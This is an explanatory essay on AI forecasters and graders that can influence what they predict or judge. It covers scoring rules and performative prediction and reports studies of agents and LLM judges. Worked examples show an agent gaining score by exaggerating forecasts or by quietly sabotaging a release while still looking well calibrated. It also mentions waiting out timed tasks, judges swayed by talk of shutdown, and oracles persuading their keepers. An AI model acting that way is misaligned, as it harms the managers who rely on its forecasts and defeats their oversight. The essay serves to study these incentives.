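# AI systems that forecast or evaluate outcomes they can influence

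## Background: forecasts and evaluations on which something depends

AI systems now supply many of the forecasts and grades that people used to get from other people. A software team asks a language model how long a job will take, or how likely a patch is to work, and another model grades the result. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) lists some production uses of such graders. They score model outputs for preference learning (training a model towards the answers a judge prefers) and content moderation, decide whether a draft needs another revision, and arbitrate between agents in longer workflows.

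A forecast or evaluation is easiest to trust when the system that produces it has no stake in the result or cannot influence it. A system that gains from a particular result and has some power to bring it about has a reason to misreport or to steer the outcome, and either can look like a good forecast from outside. Economists and market regulators encountered this problem among people long before it appeared in software, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

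### A release date

Suppose a company is developing a new product with an AI agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs as well as write text). In April, the managers also ask it for the probability that the product will ship by 30 June. On 30 June, somebody records whether the product has shipped.

If anything depends on that yes or no, it is a *settled quantity*, meaning a number or verdict that fixes a payoff, such as the team's bonus or the agent's own score as a forecaster. The agent has a *stake* if one value of the settled quantity is better for it than another. An AI system can have a stake without having money or feelings. If its developers reward it in training whenever a release meets its date, "better for the agent" can mean simply that training strengthens whatever behaviour got the release out. *Influence* is the power to change the settled quantity.

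The problem arises only when all of these conditions hold. If the agent has a stake in the forecast but is kept off the project and its estimate stays sealed, its stake can't affect whether the project finishes in June. An agent with influence but no stake may still disrupt the schedule by forecasting, but it has no reason to prefer one disruption to another. If nobody records the completion date or pays anything based on it, the agent may still work carelessly, but it gains no score or payment by doing so.

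Agents that can influence an outcome but have no stake in it are less common than they sound. For example, a company that pays its agent for accurate forecasts gives the agent a stake in the outcome matching its forecast.

An agent can influence an outcome through its forecast. Suppose it forecasts a 90% chance that a project will ship on time. The managers relax and lend two testers to another team, and the date slips. Had the forecast been 40%, they might have cut a feature and shipped on time, even though the agent touched no code in either case. (A forecast that is still accurate after everyone has reacted to it is a *fixed point*, and much of the theory of forecasts that affect their own outcomes concerns when a fixed point exists.) The agent can also influence the outcome through its actions, such as by fixing a blocking bug tonight or leaving it until July. These two kinds of influence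 need different precautions. Hiding the forecast from the managers doesn't stop the agent from delaying its work, and managers can still react to the forecast if the agent is taken off the project.

Some current agents have a fair amount of influence through action, at least over their own working time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents 222 tasks and told them to work for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did so in 4%. The agents also forecast how long the same tasks would take with no set period. Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, whereas its working time typically differed from the requested time by a factor of 1.18.

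So Astra is much better at finishing at a time someone names than at predicting when it would finish anyway. The study collected forecasts separately from runs and did not score the agents on them, so no agent had a forecast to fulfil. But an agent with this profile that was scored on its run-time forecasts would do better to choose a time and finish then than to predict when it would finish anyway. It could do this simply by waiting. In 14 of 158 transcripts that the researchers could classify, Astra appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command, which only waits. A release that depends on forty people is harder to time than a solo run, though leaving a single bug unfixed may be enough to delay it.

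### Paying for a probability

A single outcome cannot prove a forecast of 70% right or wrong, so deciding how to pay for one takes some care. A *scoring rule* is a formula, agreed beforehand, that turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. The best known is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the product ships and 0 if it does not. The score is a penalty, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the product ships and 0.49 if it does not.

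Now suppose the agent really believes 0.7. If it reports 0.7, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it reports 0.9, the penalty is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and a report of 0.5 also costs 0.25. In general, for a belief *q* and a report *p*:

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right is the added expected penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. A rule with this property is *proper*, meaning that an expert who cannot affect the event does best by reporting its true belief. It is *strictly* proper if every other report does worse. Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Absolute error, for example, rewards exaggeration. An expert that believes the probability is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1.

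Developers also use proper scoring rules to train AI systems. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the loss used to train large language models is the negative of the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule.

The second term, *q*(1 − *q*), is the penalty that remains even for an honest forecaster, because the event is uncertain. The forecaster can reduce it only by influencing *q*, and the early theory assumed that it could not. John McCarthy published one of the first papers on the subject in 1956. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that the paper was about paying a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed, in a way that would make him reveal the probabilities he actually held. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in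 *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote the 1956 paper's assumption that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event" (the principal is whoever asks for the forecast and pays for it). They add that most later work on scoring rules has kept this assumption, usually without mentioning it.

In the same letter, McCarthy also considered a contractor whose actions wholly determine how a business turns out. He conjectured that the only way to motivate the contractor fully is to sell him the business. Where the result depends on both owner and contractor, he expected theorems showing that, in general, no arrangement gets them what they could achieve as one person. He said he had no proofs. An agent that both writes the product and forecasts its release is much closer to this contractor than to the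 weatherman.

The classical theory also usually assumes that the expert cares only about the score, as Boutilier observes in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*. An expert with an interest in the decision usually has an incentive to sway it by misreporting. Even a small interest can be enough. In the arithmetic above, reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers the agent's expected score by 0.04. If a high forecast keeps the project funded, and funding is worth more than 0.04 to the agent on the same scale, the agent does better by exaggerating, even under a proper scoring rule.

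### Contracts that pay on a number

Finance has its own terms for stakes and settled quantities, which a small contract can illustrate. Suppose a baker worries that flour will become more expensive and makes a deal with a bank. On 30 June, the bank will pay the baker the published price of wheat per tonne minus $200, for each of 100 tonnes. If the published price is $215, the baker receives $1,500. If it is $190, the baker owes the bank $1,000.

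The contract is a *derivative* because its value derives from the price of something else. The baker's holding is a *position*. It gains $100 for every dollar the price of wheat rises, and the bank's opposite position loses the same amount. The published price is a *benchmark*, a number that a publisher computes from dealers' reports or from trades and that is used in contracts to set payments. On 30 June the baker and the bank exchange only money, not wheat, which is called *cash settlement*.

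In the terms of the release example, the benchmark is the settled quantity and the position is a stake. The baker has no influence on the published price. A dealer who has bought such a contract and also reports prices to the publisher has some influence on it. The same was true of the banks whose own reports determined LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark.

A contract's payout can depend on an event as well as on a price. Samotsvety's *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021) describes markets in contracts that pay $1 if something happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of $0.54 implies a probability of about 54%. Someone who buys 1,000 such contracts on the June release at that price spends $540 and either gains $460 or loses the $540.

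Companies have run markets of this kind. *Bet on It!* (Cherry, 2007) describes one at Microsoft. In August 2004, a manager there wanted to know when his team would finish a testing tool that was due in November. Todd Proebsting, a researcher at the company, opened a market with six possible answers, from "before November" to "later than February", and gave each bettor $50 to wager. The bettors included members of the development team, who could have delayed the tool to win a bet. Doing so would have been foolish with only $50 to wager, but it might have been tempting with many thousands of dollars.

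The developers had good reason to be in that market, because they had inside knowledge. Inside knowledge is easy to confuse with influence because the same people tend to have both. A developer who knows that a module is broken and bets against the release moves the price towards the truth. Other traders may call that unfair, but the bet doesn't change the release date, whereas betting against the release and then breaking the module does. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, include software releases among their examples, along with elections and sport, and note that the power to affect an outcome is sometimes what gives a trader better information.

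In their model, a bet can lead people to act without regard to what they know. Two players, Alice and Bob, can take turns trading a contract whose value is the average of two votes, which they then cast themselves. Once Alice has pushed the price above one half, her best vote is yes, whatever her private evidence and however Bob votes. Excluding everyone with influence over the outcome from such a market would avoid this, but it would also exclude many of the people worth asking.

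### Systems that only answer questions

For AI, a cleaner solution seemed to be an *oracle AI*, which *Thinking inside the box* defines as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. It writes no code and places no trades, and its answers have effects only through the people who receive them. In the release example, the agent would stop working on the project and only make forecasts. The proposal came from concern that AI systems more capable than people might pursue flawed goals with great power. As Oesterheld and colleagues summarize the reasoning, an oracle makes predictions but does not pursue goals on its own, so it could be safer and still useful for many purposes. A proper scoring rule seems like the natural way to train one.

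This removes influence through action but not through the report. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a perfect box that lets out only the oracle's answers, and point out that those answers still affect the world. In their toy economy, investors and customers react to an oracle's profit forecasts. A company that would earn 6 without a forecast earns 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6.

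They worry mainly that an oracle could talk its keepers into releasing it. They assume an arbitrarily intelligent system because a design that holds in the worst case also holds in easier ones, and they admit that nobody knows how hard such persuasion would be. The milder problem doesn't require that assumption. It requires only that readers act on the forecast, and a forecast is of little use if they don't.

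### When the number is a grade

Evaluation raises the same problem in a form that is in one respect worse. A forecast that a product will be released by the end of June can be checked on 30 June. Suppose the managers instead ask the agent to grade the finished product, and a pass lets it ship. The agent can then change the outcome by giving a different grade, and no later event will show whether the grade was accurate unless somebody checks the work independently. Whether the grade can be trusted then depends on whether the agent has a stake in it. The agent might have one, because it may have written the code, or its training reward may depend on what the grade leads to.

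Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied a similar set-up in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. One copy of a model wrote a software patch, and another copy estimated the probability that the patch was correct. The estimates were unreliable. Over 100 tasks, reviewers built on GPT-5.2 Codex gave the patches an average 73% chance of being correct, but only 35% worked. The researchers suggest that if such estimates were reliable, a company could accept the high-scoring patches automatically and send the rest to human reviewers.

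The evidence suggests that the model's overconfidence was plain error rather than a conflict of interest from judging its own work. GPT rated its own patches 23 percentage points higher than another model's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points above its own, and overconfidence appeared whoever had written the code. A reader can also correct for this kind of error. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled the GPT estimates statistically, which reduced the average gap between stated and actual success rates to about one point. The correction works because the error doesn't change in response to it, whereas a system that exaggerates for gain has reason to exaggerate more when readers discount its estimates.

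Graders with no stake in the outcome also err in other ways. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that changing only the grading model can change the scores of the same responses. Stronger graders still favoured answers for their length or position, though less than weaker ones did.

To separate error from interest, an experimenter has to hold the work fixed and vary what depends on the grade. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) did roughly this. Three models judged the same 1,520 responses safe or unsafe, with or without an added sentence about the consequences for the model under evaluation. The sentence said either that low scores would lead to retraining or shutdown, or that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users. Adding it mostly made the graders more lenient. In the largest shift, a version of DeepSeek-R1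 flagged 33.1% of a set of subtly harmful responses without the sentence and 23.3% with the deployment version.

Since the responses were identical, difficulty in reading them cannot explain the change. It is much less clear whether the graders had a stake. The consequences fell on another model, and the graders were lenient even when shown the deployment sentence, which the researchers had predicted would make them strict. The researchers suspect that the graders had been trained into a habit of avoiding conflict. If so, they were reacting to the mention of consequences rather than reasoning about them.

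## Forecasts that change what they forecast

In the release example, managers who hear a forecast of 90% relax, and managers who hear 40% cut a feature. The *response function* f maps each forecast *p* that the agent might give to the actual probability of the event once people have heard *p* and reacted. If nobody reacts, f is constant and the forecaster only has to find its value. If people do react, an accurate forecaster must give a fixed point, a forecast for which f(*p*) = *p*.

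There may be several. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the response function is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

The second term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so only those forecasts are accurate once the newspaper prints them. Printing 30%, for example, would make the actual probability 24.6%, and printing 70% would make it 71.8%.

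Accuracy can't determine which of the three forecasts the AI should give. Depositors would surely prefer 10%, but an AI that prints 10% for their sake is choosing how likely a bank run will be, when the newspaper only asked it for a forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because a forecast far from f(*p*) gives readers little to rely on. Ideally, they would want a very capable oracle not to think about its influence at all. Failing that, the oracle should prefer good fixed points to bad ones, or people could limit its use to questions with a single fixed point that they like.

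A forecaster with no preference among the three forecasts still ends up at one of them. Suppose the newspaper repeatedly measures the probability that results from its forecast and prints that as its next forecast, with readers reacting the same way each time. Starting from 50%, the forecast moves to 47.6%, then 44.6%, and eventually down to 10%. Starting from 70%, it climbs to 90%. The 60% forecast is accurate but unstable, because any small error around it grows. The newspaper's first guess therefore determines whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail.

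### When no forecast is accurate

A Covid forecast can instead prevent the outcome it predicts. Boeken and colleagues consider a forecast of rising cases that leads policy makers to impose social distancing, which prevents the rise. In their simplified version, the government imposes distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases is above 50%. Distancing always works, and without it cases always surge. Any forecast above 50% therefore makes the actual probability zero, and any other forecast makes it 100%, so every forecast is wrong. Boeken and colleagues note that some writers call this the *prophet's dilemma*.

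The forecaster could avoid this problem by giving two forecasts, one with distancing and one without. Some remedies discussed later use this idea. Some Covid forecasters took the simpler approach of predicting only a short time ahead, before new measures would have much effect. The 80% forecast, though wrong, helped its readers a great deal.

### Can a public forecast be correct?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast published with enough authority would cause activity that invalidated it, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023). Twenty years later the sociologist Robert Merton named the opposite effect the *self-fulfilling prophecy*. His best-known example was also a bank, a sound one that fails because people believe a false rumour that it is failing.

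In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which affect nothing, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction about prices could still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about election forecasts, which may draw voters to the leader (a bandwagon effect) or to the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect). All three found that an accurate public forecast exists whenever the response function (how the outcome depends on the forecast) is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps.

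For a single probability, a graph is enough to prove that a curve with no jumps has a fixed point. The graph has the forecast along the bottom, the actual probability up the side, and a diagonal line where the two are equal. At a forecast of 0, the curve f starts on or above the diagonal, because a probability can't be negative. At a forecast of 1, it ends on or below the diagonal, because a probability can't exceed 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a fixed point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to more than two possible outcomes. The Covid example has no fixed point because its curve jumps over the diagonal at 50%. If the government's chance of acting equalled the forecast instead, f(*p*) would be 1 − *p* and a forecast of 50% would be accurate.

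A continuous response can have more than one fixed point. It has exactly one if the change in the actual probability is always at most some fixed fraction, such as nine-tenths, of the change in the forecast. Suppose the release follows f(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.5*p*, because managers relax as the forecast rises. The only fixed point is 60%, and repeated correction converges to it. A first forecast of 90% leads to 45%, then 67.5%, then about 56%, with the error halving each time. The bank example doesn't meet the condition near 60%, where raising the forecast by one point raises the probability by more than 1.2 points.

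A stronger response doesn't always produce extra fixed points, but it can stop repeated corrections from reaching one. With f(*p*) = 1 − *p*, the only fixed point is 50%, but a forecaster who starts at 90% will correct to 10%, then back to 90%, and so on forever.

Proving that a fixed point exists also doesn't show how to find it. The forecaster seldom knows the response function f and can only publish forecasts and observe the outcomes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a procedure for learning from such trials that works even when f is discontinuous. The average gap between forecasts and outcomes shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of trials.

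The procedure handles the jumps by randomising. In the Covid example, the forecaster could announce 50% half the time and 50.1% the other half. The government would then act half the time, cases would surge half the time, and the average forecast would match the average outcome. This is a much weaker kind of accuracy than a fixed point, because cases always surge after a forecast of 50% and never after 50.1%. The forecaster passes only those tests that treat two nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. Perdomo acknowledges that this kind of accuracy can be of little use. In one example, a randomised forecaster of this kind has an average squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible there, while one that always forecast zero would have an error of 0.01.

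### Models that learn from their own effects

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning and gave it its current name. Its first example is a bank that uses a model to estimate the risk that loan applicants will default. The bank charges more interest to applicants the model rates as risky, and the higher payments make them more likely to default. Once the bank deploys the model, the training data no longer represents the population the model is used on.

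To describe this, let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying the model. The loss ℓ measures how badly the model does on one case *Z*. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(Z;\theta)\right]$$

Here θ appears in both the loss and the data. Ordinary machine learning treats the data as fixed, so a developer can lower the loss only by fitting the data better.

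Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect new data, fit the best model to those data and deploy that one, much as the newspaper kept correcting its forecast. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the process settles down under three conditions:

- The loss curves upwards around its minimum by at least an amount γ (it is *strongly convex*).
- The slope of the loss changes smoothly, at a rate of at most β, as the data or parameters change.
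- The data respond weakly to the model. If ε is the most that they can move for each unit of change in the parameters, ε must be less than γ/β.

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to a single resting point by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. For one probability under squared error, β equals γ, so the third condition becomes the rule that the outcome's probability must change by less than the forecast does. If any of the three conditions is dropped, there are cases in which retraining never settles. In a simple case resembling the Covid example, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever.

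A model at the resting point is *performatively stable*. It is the best model for the data that it produces, so retraining returns the same model. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of all, which is a different property. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one version of their example, the probability of heads is f(*p*) = 0.6 + 0.2*p*. The stable forecast is 75%, which is exactly right and has an expected Brier penalty of 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3% has a lower penalty, 0.1833, even though the coin then comes up heads only 76.7% of the time. The exaggeration pushes the coin further from even odds, which makes it easier to predict, and the gain outweighs the cost of being wrong. (What this does to scoring rules is the subject of the next section.)

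Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for strongly convex losses that don't change too steeply with the data, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to ε, so the two are close when the model has little influence. When it has more influence, a developer can lower the error in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *learning* and *steering*. Learning fits the model to the world as it is, while steering moves the world towards data that are easier to predict. They compare a stable model to an echo chamber because the data it generates give no reason to doubt it, even if a different model would do better.

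Stability is also far easier to check than optimality, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. A developer can test for stability by retraining on data produced under the deployed model. Testing for optimality means comparing the model with every alternative, each on the data that the alternative would have produced. In practice, that requires good knowledge of how the whole population would react to models nobody has deployed. Repeated methods are sure to find the optimum only if the performative risk is convex, which is a much stronger assumption than stability requires.

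The basic theory also assumes that the world's reaction to a model doesn't depend on the models that came before it, which can hardly be true of depositors who have just lived through a bank run. Later work relaxes this assumption. Practical guidance is less developed than the mathematics. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) reviewed 84 works and concluded that practitioners still lacked a straightforward way to judge how serious the problem was in a given case. They propose rating each use by how strongly predictions affect outcomes and how much harm could follow.

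### Measuring influence

The constant ε says how sensitive the data are to a change in the model, but it depends on how the developer happens to write down the parameters. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, offer a more direct measure of a firm's influence over a population. Take a model *m* that the firm could deploy. For each person *u*, compare their data now, *z*(*u*), with what they would be under that model, *z*ₘ(*u*), and average the distance over all *N* people. *Performative power* is the largest average that any available model could produce:

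$$P = \sup_{m} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u} \mathbb{E}\left[\text{dist}\big(z(u), z_m(u)\big)\right]$$

On a video platform, *z* might be the hours each viewer spends on political videos, and *m* might be any ranking system the platform could switch on tomorrow. The same idea applies to a single forecast. If the chance of a run on the bank is now 10%, and printing a forecast of 100% would raise it to about 95%, the newspaper's power over that probability is about 85 percentage points, even if it would never print that forecast.

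The measure is useful for oversight because an investigator only needs to know what a firm's actions could cause, not what the firm is trying to achieve or whether it succeeds. Measuring the effect of any one action gives a lower bound on the firm's performative power. Hardt and colleagues suggest using existing estimates of how much an item's position on the screen changes what people click. They also prove that a firm with little performative power gains little from steering people, so it can do nearly as well by fitting the data it already has. In their model of people who adapt to a firm's predictions, a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each person has the most power, while competition between just two firms with interchangeable services can reduce that power to zero.

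Performativity differs from *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, because it doesn't require anyone to cheat. Kehrenberg and colleagues give an example of each. If a model predicts success at school partly from the number of books at home, a family may buy books to improve its child's prediction. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it is also performative because the model has changed the data. In the second example, a navigation system tells everyone leaving a concert that a small country road is the fastest way home, and the road jams when they take it. The prediction is wrong even though nobody was trying to manipulate it, so removing people's reasons to game predictions would help only in the school example.

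### Accurate and harmful

A fixed point guarantees that a forecast matches the outcome, but not that the outcome is good, as the 90% forecast of a bank run suggests. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. Because palliative radiotherapy has side effects, a hospital wants to give it to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

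Suppose half the patients have each kind of tumour. When everyone is treated, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive six months. Treatment makes no difference to the slow group, but only 20% of the fast group survive without it. The new policy therefore cuts overall survival from 50% to 40%, yet the model scores better on *discrimination*, a measure hospitals often use to judge such models. Discrimination is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. Here it rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the patients whom the model marked as likely to die now die more often.

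This example is hypothetical, and the proofs cover a simple case with one two-valued feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. But the same problem can arise with ordinary treatment effects. In the preprint of the same paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2023) simulated a range of these effects and found harmful policies that raised discrimination by more than 0.1, as well as helpful policies that lowered it. If a hospital gives extra care to patients whom a model marks as likely to return, and fewer of them do, the model will seem to have got worse, and a hospital that tracked only its accuracy might switch it off.

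A model is *calibrated* if, for example, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. Checking calibration would catch the radiotherapy model, at least at first, because it predicted 40% survival for the fast group and only 20% survived. But the check would also flag a model that had saved lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes. Either the treatment didn't change, or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment had no effect.

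Retraining the radiotherapy model on the new data makes matters worse. The model will predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the hospital will go on withholding treatment from them, and 20% will survive. The model is now calibrated and performatively stable but still harmful, and the mistake is harder to detect because the data no longer include any treated patients with fast-growing tumours. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same problem for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If doctors withhold ECMO from stem-cell transplant patients because a model gives them low survival estimates, later improvements in ECMO could make it worth using for these patients without anyone finding out.

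A doctor's prognosis can change the outcome it predicts, even without software. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of severe brain injuries, found that a poor prognosis was a central reason for withdrawing life support, often within days, although early prognosis is very uncertain. The review cites cases in which doctors delayed withdrawal to allow organ donation and the patients recovered well. It also cites a study in which 14.5% of patients who arrived with the lowest possible score on the standard coma scale had a favourable outcome six months later. Those figures don't show how many of the patients who died after withdrawal would have recovered. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* identifies self-fulfilling prognoses as a problem even when they would have been right anyway. A patient who would have died with treatment dies because it stopped,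 and the doctors can't learn whether their prognosis was sound.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial to find out whether a model helps. The hospital gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers, then compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. The trial would reveal the harm done by the radiotherapy policy because caregivers without the model would still treat some patients with fast-growing tumours.

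## How a reward for accuracy can pay for steering the outcome

In the biased-coin example, a forecast of 83.3% scored better than the accurate forecast of 75% because it made the coin easier to predict. The forecaster had no preference between heads and tails, but the goal of maximizing its score was enough to give it an incentive to influence how the coin fell.

Even an honest forecaster has an expected Brier penalty of *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability of the event. This penalty is 0.25 at even odds, 0.09 when the event has a 90% chance and 0.0475 when it has a 95% chance. It is just as low for events that almost certainly won't happen. A forecaster that can influence the event can therefore lower its expected penalty by pushing *q* towards 0 or 1. Other strictly proper rules create similar preferences, because the expected score of an honest forecast under any of them is a strictly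 convex function of the probability (its graph curves upwards throughout), so it can't be the same for every probability.

### Steering through the report

The managers in the earlier release example relaxed when they heard a high forecast. Suppose that they now back projects that look likely to succeed, so a higher forecast brings the team more testers. The chance of shipping on time is

$$f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p$$

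Setting f(*p*) equal to *p* gives 0.6*p* = 0.36, so the only accurate forecast is 60%. Its expected Brier penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. For any other forecast, the penalty is

$$L(p) = f(p)(1-p)^2 + (1-f(p))\,p^2 = 0.36 - 0.32p + 0.2p^2$$

The slope of this curve is 0.4*p* − 0.32, which is zero at *p* = 0.8, so the agent does best by forecasting 80%. The actual chance becomes 68%, and the expected penalty is 0.232. Forecasting 12 points too high adds 0.12² = 0.0144 to the penalty, but the event is now easier to predict, which lowers the other term from 0.24 to 0.2176.

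The managers may not mind at first, since the release is more likely to ship than it would have been after an honest forecast. But they will mind if an 80% forecast leads them to promise the release to a customer.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, solves this problem for any straight-line response that moves the probability towards the forecast. If the accurate forecast is *p*\* and the response has slope α, below one half, the best report under the Brier score is

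$$p^* + \frac{\alpha(2p^*-1)}{2-4\alpha}$$

or the nearest possible probability if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. An expert therefore exaggerates whenever the accurate forecast is anything other than 50%. The table keeps the accurate forecast at 60% and varies the slope.

| Slope of the response | Best report | Actual chance | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
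| 0.2 | 63% | 61% | 0.239 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 0.200 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 92% | 0.080 |

Once the slope reaches one half, the best report is always 0% or 100%. The *p*² term in the penalty curve has coefficient 1 − 2α, which is zero at a slope of one half and negative above it, so the curve is lowest at one end. If the accurate forecast is exactly 50%, the two ends tie. In this example, the report already reaches 100% at a slope of four ninths.

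The effect reverses if managers relax when the forecast is high. With the earlier response f(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.5*p*, the accurate forecast is again 60%, but the highest-scoring report is 57.5%, which raises the actual chance to 61.25%. The agent understates the chance of success because a lower forecast makes success more certain. Chan found the same reversal in simulations where extreme forecasts pull the probability back towards 50%. A reader who suspects steering therefore can't correct for it without knowing how people respond to the forecast.

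Fines for misreporting reduce exaggeration but don't eliminate it. Chan adds an audit with an expected fine that rises with the square of the gap between the report and the accurate forecast. If the fine equals that squared gap, the best report in the 60% example falls from 80% to 63.3%. Larger fines bring it closer to 60% but never all the way, because a very small exaggeration adds almost nothing to the expected fine and still gains some reward from a more predictable outcome. The audit also works only if someone can tell how far the report is from the accurate forecast, and Chan notes that an inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible as an accurate one.

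The Brier score can reward a harmful forecast, as the newspaper that forecasts bank runs shows. Accuracy alone gave no reason to choose among its three fixed points (10%, 60% and 90%), but the forecast with the best expected Brier score is 100%, which is not a fixed point. Printing 100% makes a run 94.6% likely and has an expected penalty of 0.054, the lowest available, compared with 0.09 for printing 10% or 90%. An AI that cared only about its Brier score would therefore announce that the bank was certain to fail.

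### Steering through action

Now suppose that nobody reacts to the forecast, but the agent can work on the release. The chance of shipping is 60%, so an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.24. The agent could fix a blocking bug, raising the chance to 90%, and forecast 90% for an expected penalty of 0.09. It could also quietly break something, cutting the chance to 5%, and forecast 5% for an expected penalty of 0.0475. Sabotage therefore reduces the expected penalty by 0.1925, compared with 0.15 for fixing the bug.

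Sabotage earns a higher expected score here only because it makes the result more certain. The score doesn't favor either outcome, so raising the chance that the product ships to 95% would have earned exactly the same expected score as cutting it to 5%. But it is usually easier to ensure that a complicated project fails than that it succeeds.

Whether the agent should act at all depends on what else it gains or loses. If *w* is the weight of the Brier score in the agent's reward, Δ is the reduction in expected penalty and *c* is the cost of acting, steering pays when

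$$w\Delta > c$$

Effort, the risk of being caught and any other reward the agent gives up all count against acting. With *w* = 100, helping is worth 15 and sabotage 19.25. If these drawbacks amount to 16 for the fix and 2 for the sabotage, the agent does best by leaving the bug alone and sabotaging the release.

A small direct reward for shipping can make helping the better choice. Let *B* be the agent's reward if the product ships, and suppose that helping and sabotage take the same effort. Helping is then worth 0.15*w* + 0.3*B*, and sabotage is worth 0.1925*w* − 0.55*B*, so helping is better when *B* exceeds a twentieth of *w*. The reward for shipping gives the agent a second reason to influence the result, but in the direction the managers want.

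In both cases the forecast is honest, because the agent forecasts a 5% chance and that is the actual chance. A manager who checked the agent's record would find it well calibrated and unusually good at predicting which releases would ship, so no test of accuracy would reveal what it had done.

Making a sincere forecast can also give an agent a stake in the outcome. Once it has reported an 80% chance that the product ships, its penalty will be 0.04 if the product ships and 0.64 if it does not. Its penalty is therefore 0.6 lower if the product ships, though it had no such interest in the release before it was asked. After a report of 5%, its penalty is 0.9 lower if the product does not ship. Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Own Action*, mention a worker who delays a project so that it finishes when she predicted.

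One model concerns people who forecast their own actions. A client asks a photographer for the probability that she will take a picture tomorrow during the day rather than at night. There is a 70% chance of sun, a 20% chance of cloud and a 10% chance of rain. Working by day is worth 10 to her if it is sunny, 5 if it is cloudy and 0 if it rains, while working at night is worth 0, 5 and 8. Without a reward for accuracy, she would work by day if it was sunny and at night if it rained, and might toss a coin if it was cloudy.

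The client pays for her forecast under a strictly proper rule. If the maximum payment is 5, she does best to say 90% and always work by day in cloudy weather, since the coin toss only made her harder to predict. If it is 10, she does best to say 100% and work by day even in the rain. Oka and colleagues prove that a strictly proper rule always makes her best forecast match what she goes on to do, and that no other kind of rule guarantees this. They count the result as a success because the client wanted to plan around her. She sometimes gives up the option she would have preferred, but her loss never exceeds the maximum payment. A company that wants a reliable release date might accept this tradeoff, as long as the agent can't choose a bad date.

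### How inaccurate the best report can be

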